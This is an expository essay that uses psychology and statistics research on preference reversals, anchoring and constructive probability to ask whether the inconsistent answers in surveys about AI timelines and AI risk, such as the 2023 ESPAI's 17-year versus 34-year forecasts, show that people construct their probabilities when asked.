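# Whether unstable survey answers about AI risk show that people's probabilities are constructed

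## Credences, elicitation and three explanations of unstable answers

Surveys about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) ask people for probabilities and dates, such as how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe or how soon machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The answers depend heavily on the form of the question. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asked AI researchers the second of these questions in two logically equivalent forms. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers who got one form gave a 50% chance of machines reaching this point within 17 years, while those who got the other gave a 50% chance within 34 years.

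A gap of that size could mean that each researcher had a definite view and reported it badly, or that many had no definite view until they were asked and then formed one from whatever the question offered. Psychologists who found similar instability in people's preferences favoured the second explanation. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) says that people often construct their preferences while answering, and he applies the idea to beliefs as well. Whether it holds for individual probabilities about AI depends on what such a probability is, how researchers obtain it, and which kind of instability they have observed.

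### Credence and elicitation

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim. It is usually written as a number from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true), or as a percentage. Someone with a credence of 0.3 that it will rain tomorrow thinks rain is less likely than not and, if she is consistent, has a credence of 0.7 that it will stay dry. Two people with different evidence can have different credences in the same claim without either making a mistake. A credence is different from the number a person types into a survey, and the dispute is about what existing opinion, if any, that number reflects.

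Elicitation is the procedure used to get a person to state a probability or a date. It includes the wording, the response scale, any examples, the order of the questions and any payment for accuracy. In *Knowing What You Want* (1988), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein describe an article of faith among people who study judgements of value, that respondents have reasonably well-defined opinions and careful questioning draws these out without changing them. They argue that when people do not know what they want, the procedure can add random error by confusing them, add systematic error by hinting at a correct answer, and produce unduly extreme answers by suggesting that their opinions are clearer than they are. Each of these effects can occur just as easily with questions about probability.

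Such answers look unstable when judged by the standard of physical measurement. One can find the heavier of two objects by placing them on opposite pans of a balance or by weighing each separately on a sliding scale, and both methods give the same order. Slovic calls the corresponding requirement for judgements "procedure invariance", meaning that equivalent ways of eliciting an attitude should give the same result.

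### Two ways of reading one curve

For questions about dates, "equivalent" has an exact meaning. Suppose an invented forecaster, Ana, thinks about when some AI milestone will arrive. For every future time *t* she has a credence that the milestone will have arrived by then. Call it *F*(*t*). Plotted against time, these credences make a cumulative probability curve. The curve can rise or stay flat but can never fall, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. Here are some points on Ana's curve:

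| Years from now | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's credence that the milestone has arrived | 10% | 25% | 50% | 80% | 90% |

A fixed-years question gives several future dates, *t*, and asks for the probability, *F*(*t*), that the event will happen by each. If the dates are 10, 20 and 50 years away, Ana should answer 25%, 50% and 80%. A fixed-probabilities question gives several values of *F*(*t*) and asks for the year, *t*, by which each is reached. For 10%, 50% and 90%, Ana should answer 5, 20 and 80 years.

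It follows that a consistent person's two sets of answers must fit together, even where they concern different points. Suppose Ana says that the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving within 12 years, but a 30% chance of arriving within 20. The chance within 20 years cannot be lower than the chance within 12, so either at least one answer misstates her credences or she has no consistent credences to state. The mismatch is milder if she gives 25% for year 10 and 50% for year 12. Those answers are consistent, but she would need some reason to think the milestone has a 25% chance of arriving in those two years. The fixed-probabilities question can also lack a true answer, because a person who thinks the milestone has only a 70% chance of ever arriving cannot name a year for 90%.

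Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, used both questions in the 2016 edition of the survey. They note that the two forms are logically equivalent except that they sample different points on the curve, yet the form made a difference in every prediction question they asked. They knew of no clear guidance on which form gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two. This is a reasonable enough way to make a forecast. But it works as a measure of belief only if there is a belief somewhere between the two answers, which is the point in dispute.

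### Three explanations

Slovic opens with a joke about three baseball umpires, taken from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. The umpires represent three views of how people answer questions about their values. On the first view, people report an existing value with possible bias, as they might report a body temperature. On the second, they know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. On the third, they construct their values while answering. Unstable answers count against the second view, since people don't give a different product for seven times eight when the question changes form. The first and third views have counterparts for probability, and philosophers have added another possibility.

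On the view that people have a *stored credence with response error*, Ana has a settled credence before anyone asks, and her answer reports it with noise or bias. A simple version is

answer = credence + bias of the question's form + random error.

The bias might come from the response scale, and the random error from haste or a vague memory. If the view is right, a researcher who knows the bias and asks Ana often enough can recover her credence by subtracting the bias and averaging out the error.

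On the *constructed credence* view, Ana has no settled credence before she is asked. She has some facts about AI, a general mood about technology and a few half-remembered arguments, and she makes an answer from these and from cues in the question. If the question gives a date, she may think about how little can happen in ten years, while a question that gives a probability may lead her to picture the event and look for a year to put it in. Her answer can be sincere and even well reasoned, but subtracting a bias from it makes no sense, because she had no earlier number for it to deviate from.

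If people have *indeterminate credences*, Ana has an attitude before the question, but it fixes only a range, and she picks a point from that range because she has to give a single number. Anna Mahtani gives the example of a credence about midsummer's day in London in 2026 that covers the whole range from 0.01 to 0.05, and traces versions of the idea back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. Philosophers use ranges for two different things. Isaac Levi (2000), in *Imprecise and indeterminate probabilities*, distinguishes people who hold a numerically definite judgement but can express it only roughly from people whose judgement is itself indefinite. The statistician I. J. Good, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* reads him, wanted ranges because people have only imperfect access to their beliefs through introspection. That reason is compatible with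 a stored credence. Only Levi's stronger claim, that it is sometimes rational to make no definite probability judgement, gives an explanation distinct from a stored credence.

In their simplest forms the three views lead to different expectations:

| Test | Stored credence with response error | Constructed credence | Indeterminate credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same question | Answers scatter around one value | Similar answers as long as cues and memory stay the same | Answers wander within a range |
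| Changing its form | A shift that a correction for each form removes | A shift with the cues, and no common value behind the forms | A shift that stops at the edges of the range |
| Careful thought | Less scatter around the same value | A new answer, which may then last | A narrower range, or the same one if evidence is thin |
| Expertise | Smaller errors | Steadier answers on matters the expert has already worked through | A narrower range where the expert has better evidence |
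| Incentives | Fewer careless errors | More effort, but the form still matters | No single point to find, however large the reward |
| Agreement with behaviour | Actions fit the corrected credence in many settings | Actions fit the answer mainly where the cues are alike | Actions are steady only if the whole range favours one option |

Several of these tests don't separate the views well. A steady answer to an unchanged question is weak evidence of a stored credence, because a person who made up a number last month may remember it, or may well make up the same number again from the same materials and cues. Comparing experts with novices has a similar weakness, because all three views allow that experts will give steadier answers. A change after careful thought is also hard to interpret, because someone who thinks hard about AI for an hour may come across an argument she had never considered,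 which ought to move even a stored credence.

Changing the form is more informative, particularly when the same people answer in several forms. If a correction for each form makes a person's answers agree, a stored credence becomes more plausible. If people's ranking also changes, so that those who looked most worried under one form look least worried under another, it is hard to see what stable number the answers could reflect. Inferring a stored probability from a stable ranking is less secure, because people might store only a stable but coarse attitude ("quite worried", "not very worried") and construct a number from it when a survey requires one.

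The same explanation need not apply to every person or every question. A forecaster who has published a date for an AI milestone presumably has a stored credence about that milestone, but may still have to construct an answer when asked about human extinction.

### Four kinds of instability

Writers on AI risk apply the word "unstable" to at least four different findings, and they bear on individuals to very different degrees.

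*Different people give different answers.* In the 2023 survey, researchers' views on the long-run effects of advanced AI ranged from extremely optimistic to extremely pessimistic. This spread is disagreement between respondents, and it would look the same even if every respondent had a settled credence.

*Groups that get different wordings give different answers.* The answers of 17 and 34 years are an example. No researcher in the survey gave both, because Grace and colleagues gave each participant the same form of question throughout to avoid confusion.

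*One person gives conflicting answers at the same time.* Ana's 50% within 12 years and 30% within 20 years would be an example. The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger discrepancy in the general public. The median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2% when respondents answered in percentages and 1 in 30 million when they filled in a "1-in-X" chance.

When one person's answers change over time, it is hard to tell whether the answers are unstable or the person has learned something. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports identical surveys taken before and after an event at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The researchers could match the two sets of answers for 89 people. Between the surveys, those people listened to a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session, so any change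 in their probabilities may have come from hearing arguments that were new to them.

Some patterns of change, however, are hard to explain as learning. A Bayesian, meaning someone who revises credences by the rules of probability as evidence arrives, cannot expect her credence to move in a particular direction. Her present credence has to equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A reader's comment on the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* applies this to someone who swings between 20% and 30%. At 20%, she can give at most a two-thirds chance to being at 30% next, because two-thirds of 30% is already 20%, even if the alternative is zero. At 30%, she can give at most a seven-eighths chance to dropping back to 20%, and that limit assumes the alternative is certainty that the event will happen. The chance of ten such round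 trips is then at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, which is less than half of one percent. Someone who goes back and forth every week is therefore almost certainly not following the evidence, though a single swing proves little.

Only conflicts within one person's answers, or changes in those answers over time, are direct evidence about an individual. Trends between surveys can look like changes of mind, but they may reflect differences between the people surveyed. For example, the ESPAI's combined forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, but the two surveys had different groups of respondents.

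### What random assignment shows about individuals

A *between-group design* randomly assigns people different versions of a question. We can learn something about individuals from the results, though less than readers often suppose. Each respondent has two possible answers, the one she would give to form A and the one she would give to form B, but the survey records only one. Because the forms are assigned at random, the two groups should be alike in every other respect, apart from chance differences, which large samples reduce and statistical tests account for. So if the groups' answers differ by more than chance can explain, some people would have answered differently had they received the other form.

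The result does not show who those people are or how far each would have moved. Suppose the average probability of some disaster is 20% under form A and 10% under form B. Everyone might answer ten points lower under B. Alternatively, out of every ten people, six might answer twenty points lower, two ten points higher and two the same, or one could go from 100% to zero while the others stay put. The averages show only that at least a tenth of the people must have different answers to the two forms, since nobody's probability can move by more than 100 points.

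Equal overall results under two forms of a question don't prove that individual answers are stable either. Three people could answer 5%, 10% and 20% to one form and, in the same order, 10%, 20% and 5% to the other. The median and average would be the same under both forms, even though every person's answer changed. When the ESPAI gave different researchers one of three similar questions about human extinction, the medians were all 5% or 10%. That is reassuring about the survey's overall results, but it doesn't show how much any one researcher's answer would have changed between questions.

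A difference between groups also doesn't show which of the three explanations is right, because a bias in reporting would produce it, and so would constructing probabilities from different cues or picking different values from the same range. It is evidence only against the view that people know their credences directly and report them exactly.

To go further, researchers need a *within-person design*, in which the same person answers more than one version of a question, or the same version more than once. If the two versions come minutes apart, respondents may notice the connection and adjust one answer to match the other, which hides the instability. If the versions come months apart, respondents may have forgotten their earlier answers, but they may also have learned something in the meantime. A control group solves much of this problem. Researchers randomly assign some people to get the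 same form both times and the rest to switch forms. Changes in the answers of people who repeat the form measure ordinary fluctuation and learning over the interval, and any additional change among those who switch is due to the change of form.

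## How experiments on preferences led to the idea of construction

The case for construction began with experiments on gambles. Gambles suit research on preference because each consists only of the amounts a person might win or lose and the chance of each. Standard economic theory assumes that a person attaches some value to every gamble, and that this value decides both which of two gambles she picks and what price she puts on each. In 1968 Slovic and his fellow psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein found that the chances of winning and losing had the most influence on people's choices, while the sums of money had the most influence on their prices. This did not fit the theory, because it implied that with the right pair of gambles, the same person should choose one and put a higher price on the other.

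### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets such as the following. The last column gives each bet's average result per play over many plays.

| | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

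In their first experiment, 173 male students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work they saw the bets again, one at a time. They imagined owning a ticket to play each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

Suppose a student, Ben, chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but an hour later asks $3.90 for the safe bet and $7 for the long shot. His prices rank the bets in the opposite order from his choice, which psychologists call a preference reversal. Of the 173 students in the experiment, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it.

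Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the pattern by how people set prices. People start from the amount they could win, because it is already in dollars, and adjust downward for the chance of losing, usually by too little. A 33% chance of $16 needs a large adjustment, while a 99% chance of $4 needs hardly any. Students' prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 above the bets' expected value. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supported the idea that people use different information when choosing and when pricing. The difference in possible losses was related to which bet people chose but had no effect on their prices, while the ratio between the two prizes affected prices but had almost no relation to choices.

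Carelessness does not explain much of this. Two thirds of the students in the first experiment never described a preference as "slight". In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel. They went through the choices and prices three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round, but 11 still produced reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found that a single true order of preferences plus random slips could not account for the results in any of the three experiments.

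They then tried to talk these 11 students out of their answers. If a student wouldn't change them, the experimenter showed him how they could lose him money. In Ben's case, the experimenter would sell him the long shot for $7, let him swap it for the safe bet he says he prefers, and buy the safe bet back for $3.90. Ben would then own no bet and be $3.10 poorer, and the experimenter could start again. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing about this "money pump". Two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers showed how they really felt about the bets.

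Slovic describes a later version of the experiment at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. In one typical pair of bets, gamblers chose each bet about equally often, but 88% of them put a higher price on the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet. So knowing which bet a gambler chose barely helped predict which one she would price higher.

Economists were sceptical. David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments openly designed to discredit the psychologists' findings as applied to economics, and reported them in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, any of which would have made the reversals irrelevant to economic theory. They added special incentives in case students did not care about imaginary money, and tested whether people asked high prices out of a habit of bargaining. They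 also let people say that they had no preference, controlled for the order of the tasks, and had economists run the sessions in case psychologists made people behave oddly. The reversals remained. Other economists then raised the stakes or put the cash on the desk in front of participants. By Slovic's account, putting the cash on the desk lowered the rate of reversals somewhat, but many reversals remained in both cases.

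### From reversals to construction

Written out as an argument, the reasoning that leads from these results to construction is:

1. Choosing and pricing are equivalent ways of finding out which bet a person prefers, yet they systematically put the bets in different orders.
2. Neither procedure has a better claim than the other to show the person's real order.
3. Therefore the person had no order, before the questioning, for either procedure to report.

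In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested whether the conflict comes from the difference between choosing and pricing, or from circular preferences, which would make people contradict themselves even if they only made choices. Their test adds a fixed sum of cash that lies between the person's two prices. Ben priced the safe bet at $3.90 and the long shot at $7, so he might choose between each bet and $5. If he takes $5 over the long shot, his $7 price was too high by the standard of his own choices. If he prefers the long shot to $5, and $5 to the safe bet, his choices are circular, since he earlier chose the safe bet over the long shot. Only 10% of the reversals were circular. The other 90% came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing, and nearly two thirds of all the reversals came from overpricing the long shot alone.

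That result also lends some support to the view that people have stored preferences. If most of the inconsistency comes from overpricing one kind of bet, perhaps people have real preferences that choices reveal and prices distort. Slovic points out that calling the long shot "overpriced" only means that its price is too high relative to people's choices, which doesn't show that the choices are right. Choices have their own bias. In one study he describes, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that saved each life at a lower cost. Other people saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make them equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives. When people have to choose, they seem to rely on the consideration they find most important, perhaps because it is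 the easiest to defend. Judging by the choices, the public wants to pay for the extra lives, but the filled-in figures imply the opposite, and the data can't settle which method to trust.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow logically. Two thermometers can disagree, and a nurse may have no reason to trust either more than the other, but the patient still has a temperature. One could close the gap by claiming that a preference is just a pattern in what people choose and say, so that without a consistent pattern there is no preference. Or one could argue, as the psychologists mostly do, that construction is the better explanation. Starting from the prize and adjusting downward explains the students' prices without assuming that they held a value beforehand. This argument is persuasive for a bet that a student first saw ten seconds ago, but it would be much less so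 for his preference between tea and coffee.

The main statements of the view allow for that difference. Slovic applies it to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes, surgical treatments and environments. He says people work out their preferences about such things with whatever strategy the task suggests, rather than reading them off a "master list". They may start from one number and adjust it, ignore small differences, or recast the problem until one option looks better in every way. Baruch Fischhoff, in *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991), contrasts two assumptions researchers make. One is that people have a ready answer to any question a researcher can put clearly. The other is that they have only a few basic values and must derive anything more specific when asked. Fischhoff thinks ready answers are more likely when a topic is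 familiar and simple, when people have experienced the consequences themselves, and when they have had a chance to hear it discussed. Questions about AI catastrophe now meet the last condition for many people, but largely fail to meet the others.

If people build values when asked, they may also build them badly. Slovic describes an experiment in which 41% of respondents chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. Such answers are a problem for governments that use surveys to decide what environmental protection is worth. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Robin Gregory therefore proposed that a survey should help people break a value into its parts and put it together openly. They compared the survey's designer to an architect rather than an archaeologist. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) extended the comparison with a "building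 code". It described faults that can occur as people construct a preference and gave guidelines for limiting them. The right code depends on the survey's purpose, because a planner designing a policy wants to know what people would value after thinking about costs they had overlooked, whereas a shopkeeper predicting behaviour wants to know what customers will do while still overlooking them. On this view, one person's constructed value can be better than another's even though neither of them had a value beforehand.

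### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

In a preference reversal, people's answers contradict each other, but answers can also be consistent with each other and still depend on an arbitrary number. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wines, chocolates and computer accessories. The students said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the highest price they would pay. Their answers could lead to a real purchase. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines than for the other.

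The students might not have known what a keyboard cost in the shops, so Ariely and colleagues ran a test with something that has no market price. They paid people to listen to an unpleasant noise, which everyone sampled beforehand. They asked some participants whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for sounds of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group for about 40. Both groups sensibly wanted more for longer sounds, in much the same proportions, and the gap between them did not appear to narrow over nine rounds.

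In another experiment, everybody priced a 300-second sound after pricing one other sound. Those who had started with a 100-second sound wanted an average of $5.56 for the 300-second one, and those who had started with a 600-second sound wanted $3.65. People seem to have had little idea what to ask for the first sound, whatever its length, but then asked more for a longer sound and less for a shorter one. Ariely and colleagues also found that the starting amounts changed what people charged for the noise but not where they ranked it among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off.

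Their explanation has something in common with both construction and indeterminacy. They suggest that a shopper begins with a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and $10 to $50 for a rare one. If someone offers her the ordinary wine at $25, the range doesn't determine her answer, and some irrelevant influence may lead her to say yes. That answer then serves as a precedent. She will say yes to the rare wine at $25 too, because it is obviously worth more, and any price she names later has to fit with both answers. Answering can thus turn an indeterminate attitude into a fairly definite stored one.

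Researchers dispute how much these experiments show. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One swallow doesn't make a summer*, ran new tests of anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later answer, and urged caution about striking first results. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on their blog Data Colada, replied that the new results agreed entirely with the original ones and that Maniadis and colleagues had misread them as a failure to replicate. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a review that pools decades of studies, reports a large effect overall, even after a correction for unpublished failures, but also reports that the effect shrinks or vanishes when the number is random or when people have an incentive to answer well. Social security digits are effectively random and the students could end up spending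 real money, so the gap between $16 and $56 is probably a poor guide to how far people's valuations usually move. The experiments in which people first considered a plausible price are somewhat more reliable evidence.

### Whether practice reveals a preference

In 1996 Plott, who had failed with Grether to make the reversals disappear, offered a different explanation of such results, the *discovered preference hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, people have consistent preferences but need practice to find out what they are. When they first meet an unfamiliar task, their choices are impulsive and partly random. With repetition, feedback and something at stake, their choices become more considered and closer to what economic theory predicts. Eventually they also take account of how other people will reason. If Plott is right, the instability the psychologists found shows only that their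 subjects had not had enough practice to find out what they wanted.

Slovic reports that Chu and Chu in 1990, and Cox and Grether a few years later, eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) describe Cox and Grether's result more modestly, as a reduction in how often reversals occurred. Trading alone is not enough to eliminate reversals, which persisted when Knez and Smith let people trade the bets in an experimental market, and when Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien ran the money pump on people whose answers conflicted.

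The successful experiments may not have uncovered preferences that people already had, though. A person who loses money whenever her prices and choices conflict will learn to make them agree, whether or not she already had a preference. To tell discovery from training, researchers would have to show people different irrelevant cues at the start and then let them gain experience. The influence of the cue should fade if each person is discovering a value she already had, but it can last indefinitely if she is making her later answers fit her earlier ones.

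Ariely and colleagues came close to running this test. They asked some small groups to consider hearing the noise for 10 cents and others for a dollar, both arbitrary amounts, then held auctions within each group in which the lowest bidders were paid to listen. Over nine rounds, experience brought bids closer together within each group, but the groups did not approach a common price. The payment per sound averaged 59 cents in the groups that had started with a dollar and 8 cents in those that had started with 10 cents. Plott could fairly answer that nine rounds in 25 minutes gave people little chance to learn. *The Synthesis of Preference* takes a middle position, arguing that researchers should study both constructed and inherent preferences. That seems right as far as it goes, since people need not have the same kind of attitude to everything.

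The hypothesis is also of little help where people can't practice. A trader can price the same bet fifty times and see what happens, but someone estimating the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century can't learn from repeated outcomes.

### The constructive view of probability

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1992) treat beliefs and preferences together in *Behavioral Decision Research*, as Slovic does. Ariely and colleagues go further, remarking in an aside that a well-known experiment by Tversky and Kahneman and many similar studies seemed to show that people have no existing probability distribution over quantities they don't know. In that experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower, and then estimated it. Their estimates tended to be higher when the wheel stopped at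 a higher number.

Statisticians had reached a similar view before the first experiments on preference reversal. A Bayesian analysis needs a *prior distribution*, which describes how a person spreads her credence over the possible values of an unknown quantity before seeing the data. In 1967 Robert Winkler asked people to state their priors by several techniques, such as giving points on a probability curve directly or saying how their opinion would change if they saw an imaginary sample of data. A person with a single prior should give the same distribution under every technique, but people gave different ones. Winkler concluded that people have no built-in prior for a statistician to collect, only knowledge that takes work to turn into numbers.

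Glenn Shafer made this the basis of a theory in "Constructive probability" (1981). In his view, judging a probability means comparing one's evidence with a standard example in which the chances are known. When a Bayesian gives a treaty a 30% chance by spring, she means that her evidence supports the treaty about as strongly as knowing that 30 of 100 balls are red supports drawing a red one. She makes this comparison herself, and she can make it well or carelessly.

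Other standard examples can lead to different numbers from the same evidence. Suppose a witness says that the treaty will be signed, and there is a 60% chance that she is reliable. If she is unreliable, her statement is no evidence either way. Shafer's theory of belief functions would give a degree of belief of 0.6 to the treaty being signed and 0 to its not being signed, and leave the remaining 0.4 uncommitted. A Bayesian has to divide up that 0.4 as well, and so must estimate how likely the treaty would be if the witness were unreliable. If that estimate is 50%, the Bayesian's credence in the treaty being signed is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Shafer would ask which comparison suits the evidence, rather than which number was in the person's head beforehand.

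Shafer and Tversky developed the idea in "Languages and designs for probability judgment" (1985). They treat theories of probability as languages in which people can analyse evidence and express how far it supports a claim. Each language allows different *designs*, which are plans for dividing a judgement into smaller ones. Ana might judge directly how likely some AI disaster is. Or she might judge that a certain kind of system has a 60% chance of being built and, if built, a 50% chance of causing the disaster, and multiply these to get 30%. (She would have to add something for any other route to the disaster.) If her direct judgement was 10%, Shafer and Tversky's approach suggests asking which design makes better use of what she knows, whereas a believer in stored credences would ask which figure distorts her real opinion. If she has good evidence about what companies plan to build and only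 a vague sense of the whole, as she may, the multiplication probably deserves more trust.

### How far beliefs resemble preferences

The gambling results can't be applied directly to credences, because in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments the chances were printed on the page. A student who read that a bet had a 33% chance of winning presumably believed it both when he chose and when he set a price, so the instability in his behaviour didn't come from his credence. Lichtenstein and Slovic warned against inferring people's subjective probabilities from their bids or choices, because the inferred probabilities are likely to vary with the kind of response. So if Ana's bets on AI imply a credence of 5% under one procedure and 15% under another, she might still have a single credence, and the difference could come from how she turns it into a price.

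Unlike most tastes, beliefs can also be checked against facts. If a forecaster says "70%" on a hundred occasions and the event happens on 40 of them, she has made a mistake, even if her answers are perfectly consistent. No similar record could show that someone was wrong to offer $20 for a bottle of wine she would enjoy. Beliefs can also be judged against evidence before anyone knows the outcome, since a credence that ignores half of what a person knows is worse than one that takes account of it. These standards make it easier to write a building code for probabilities than for preferences, because one can compare procedures by the accuracy of the forecasts they produce.

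The existence of a right answer doesn't mean that people already have a credence that matches it. Most people asked for 37 times 48 can't recall the answer and have to work it out, and their result, 1,776, is correct even if they have never thought about the question before. A probability can likewise be well founded even though the person has only just formed it. It is also possible to hold a badly mistaken credence for years.

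For the same reason, a procedure that gives better forecasts does not necessarily report people's existing credences more faithfully. Suppose fixed-years questions about AI turned out to be more accurate than fixed-probabilities questions. That would be a good reason to use them, but they might do better because they prompt people to think about how much can happen in ten years. If so, they would be helping people build a better credence. Their accuracy would not be evidence that people had that credence before they were asked, so it would not undermine the premise that no procedure is privileged.

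Instability is also less damning for beliefs than for preferences because the way a researcher asks a question can be evidence about the answer. If a survey offers the dates 2030, 2040 and 2050, a respondent may reasonably suspect that experts chose them because they thought those dates were worth asking about. A small shift toward them could be ordinary learning by someone who has a stored credence. Ariely and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by letting people hear the noise and, in one version, by taking the first price from the person's social security number. Surveys about AI rarely have such safeguards. But learning cannot explain everything, because a respondent who is unsure of her arithmetic should not learn very different things from two questions about the same curve.

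A credence resembles a taste more closely when the evidence settles less. Someone who knows that an urn holds 30 red balls out of 100 has almost no freedom in her credence that the next ball drawn will be red, and two careful people will construct the same number. For an AI catastrophe by 2100, there is no agreed record of similar cases, and careful people who have read the same arguments still give very different probabilities. People will eventually learn whether the event happened, but one outcome is very little evidence about whether 2% or 20% was the better number to have given. In such a case, a person has reasons to rule out some answers as careless, but she may have no reason to prefer one of the remaining answers until a question leads her to it.

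## AI surveys that give different people different questions

Few AI researchers have thought hard about the questions they answer in surveys about AI's future. Grace and colleagues report that only 7.6% of respondents to the 2023 ESPAI had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people, and 10.3% about how such machines would affect society. Respondents picked one of five answers to describe how much they had thought about the effects on society. The lowest, "very little", came with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Anyone who picked it and then gave a probability of human extinction had presumably worked out the number on the spot.

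In October 2023 AI Impacts, the research group that organises the ESPAI, emailed about 20,000 researchers who had published in at least one of six leading AI venues in 2022. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting mainly people worried about AI. 2,778 researchers took part. The software chose at random which questions each person saw, so most questions went to only a fraction of the respondents. Each random choice was independent of the others, except that each person got the same form of timing question throughout.

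People who received the fixed-probabilities form of a timing question gave a year for each of the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%. Those who received the fixed-years form gave a probability for 10, 20 and 50 years from the survey, or for 10, 20 and 40 years if the question was about high-level machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues define that milestone as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

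The 2023 answers are out of date as forecasts, but they are still useful here for what they show about questions. AI has advanced quickly since then. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that by March 2026, AI systems were good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, over a decade sooner than forecasters had predicted. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and its FAQ describes those results as coming soon. The April 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still relies on the 2023 edition.

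### Twenty years in one group, forty in the other

The published figures of 17 and 34 years for high-level machine intelligence come from statistical processing. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the numbers that people had typed in. These are the median answers, with the fixed-probabilities answers placed under the years that people named:

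| Years from the survey | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities group | 10% | | 50% | | 90% |
| Fixed-years group | | 10% | 30% | 50% | |

Both rows contain 10% and 50%, but the fixed-years group puts each of them twice as far in the future. At 20 years, the only point where the rows overlap, the fixed-years group's median is 30% and the other group's is 50%. The later answers are also hard to reconcile. Someone who accepted the fixed-years group's 50% at 40 years and the other group's 90% at 50 years would have to believe that the probability rises by 40 percentage points in ten years.

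The spread of the answers, unlike the medians, sets a minimum for how many people would have contradicted themselves. Adamczewski gives figures for a different milestone, the point when machines could do the job of a retail salesperson. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of people said this would become 50% likely by 2043. In the fixed-years group, a quarter of people gave it a chance of 30% or less by 2043. If those people had received the other form and answered consistently, they would all have named a date after 2043 for the 50% mark, but only about 15% of the people who received that form did. So at least a tenth of the researchers must have been disposed to give conflicting answers to the two forms. The true share could be much larger, since this calculation counts only conflicts around a single point on the curve.

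The form of the question explains only part of the variation in people's answers. Within the fixed-years group, the middle 70% of answers about the chance of high-level machine intelligence within 20 years ran from 4% to 75%, a range far wider than the 20-point gap between the two groups' medians. Answers also vary widely in other surveys that use a single wording. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a standing group of experts, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 one quarter of these experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%.

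### Why the published figures are 17 and 34

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a type of smooth curve, to the three points given by each respondent's typed answers. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each future year. Each published date is the year in which this average reached 50%.

The averaging accounts for most of the difference between the published figure of 34 years and the raw medians. In the fixed-years group, the average probability was 34.7% at 20 years and 54.6% at 40 years, higher than the medians of 30% and 50% because a minority gave very high probabilities. A straight line between the two averages crosses 50% at about 35 years.

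The researchers averaged probabilities rather than the years that people named in the fixed-probabilities group, because a few respondents typed in enormous numbers. The average answer was 1,310 years for a 50% chance and about 457,000 years for a 90% chance. Probabilities can't go above 100%, so a few extreme answers have much less effect on their average.

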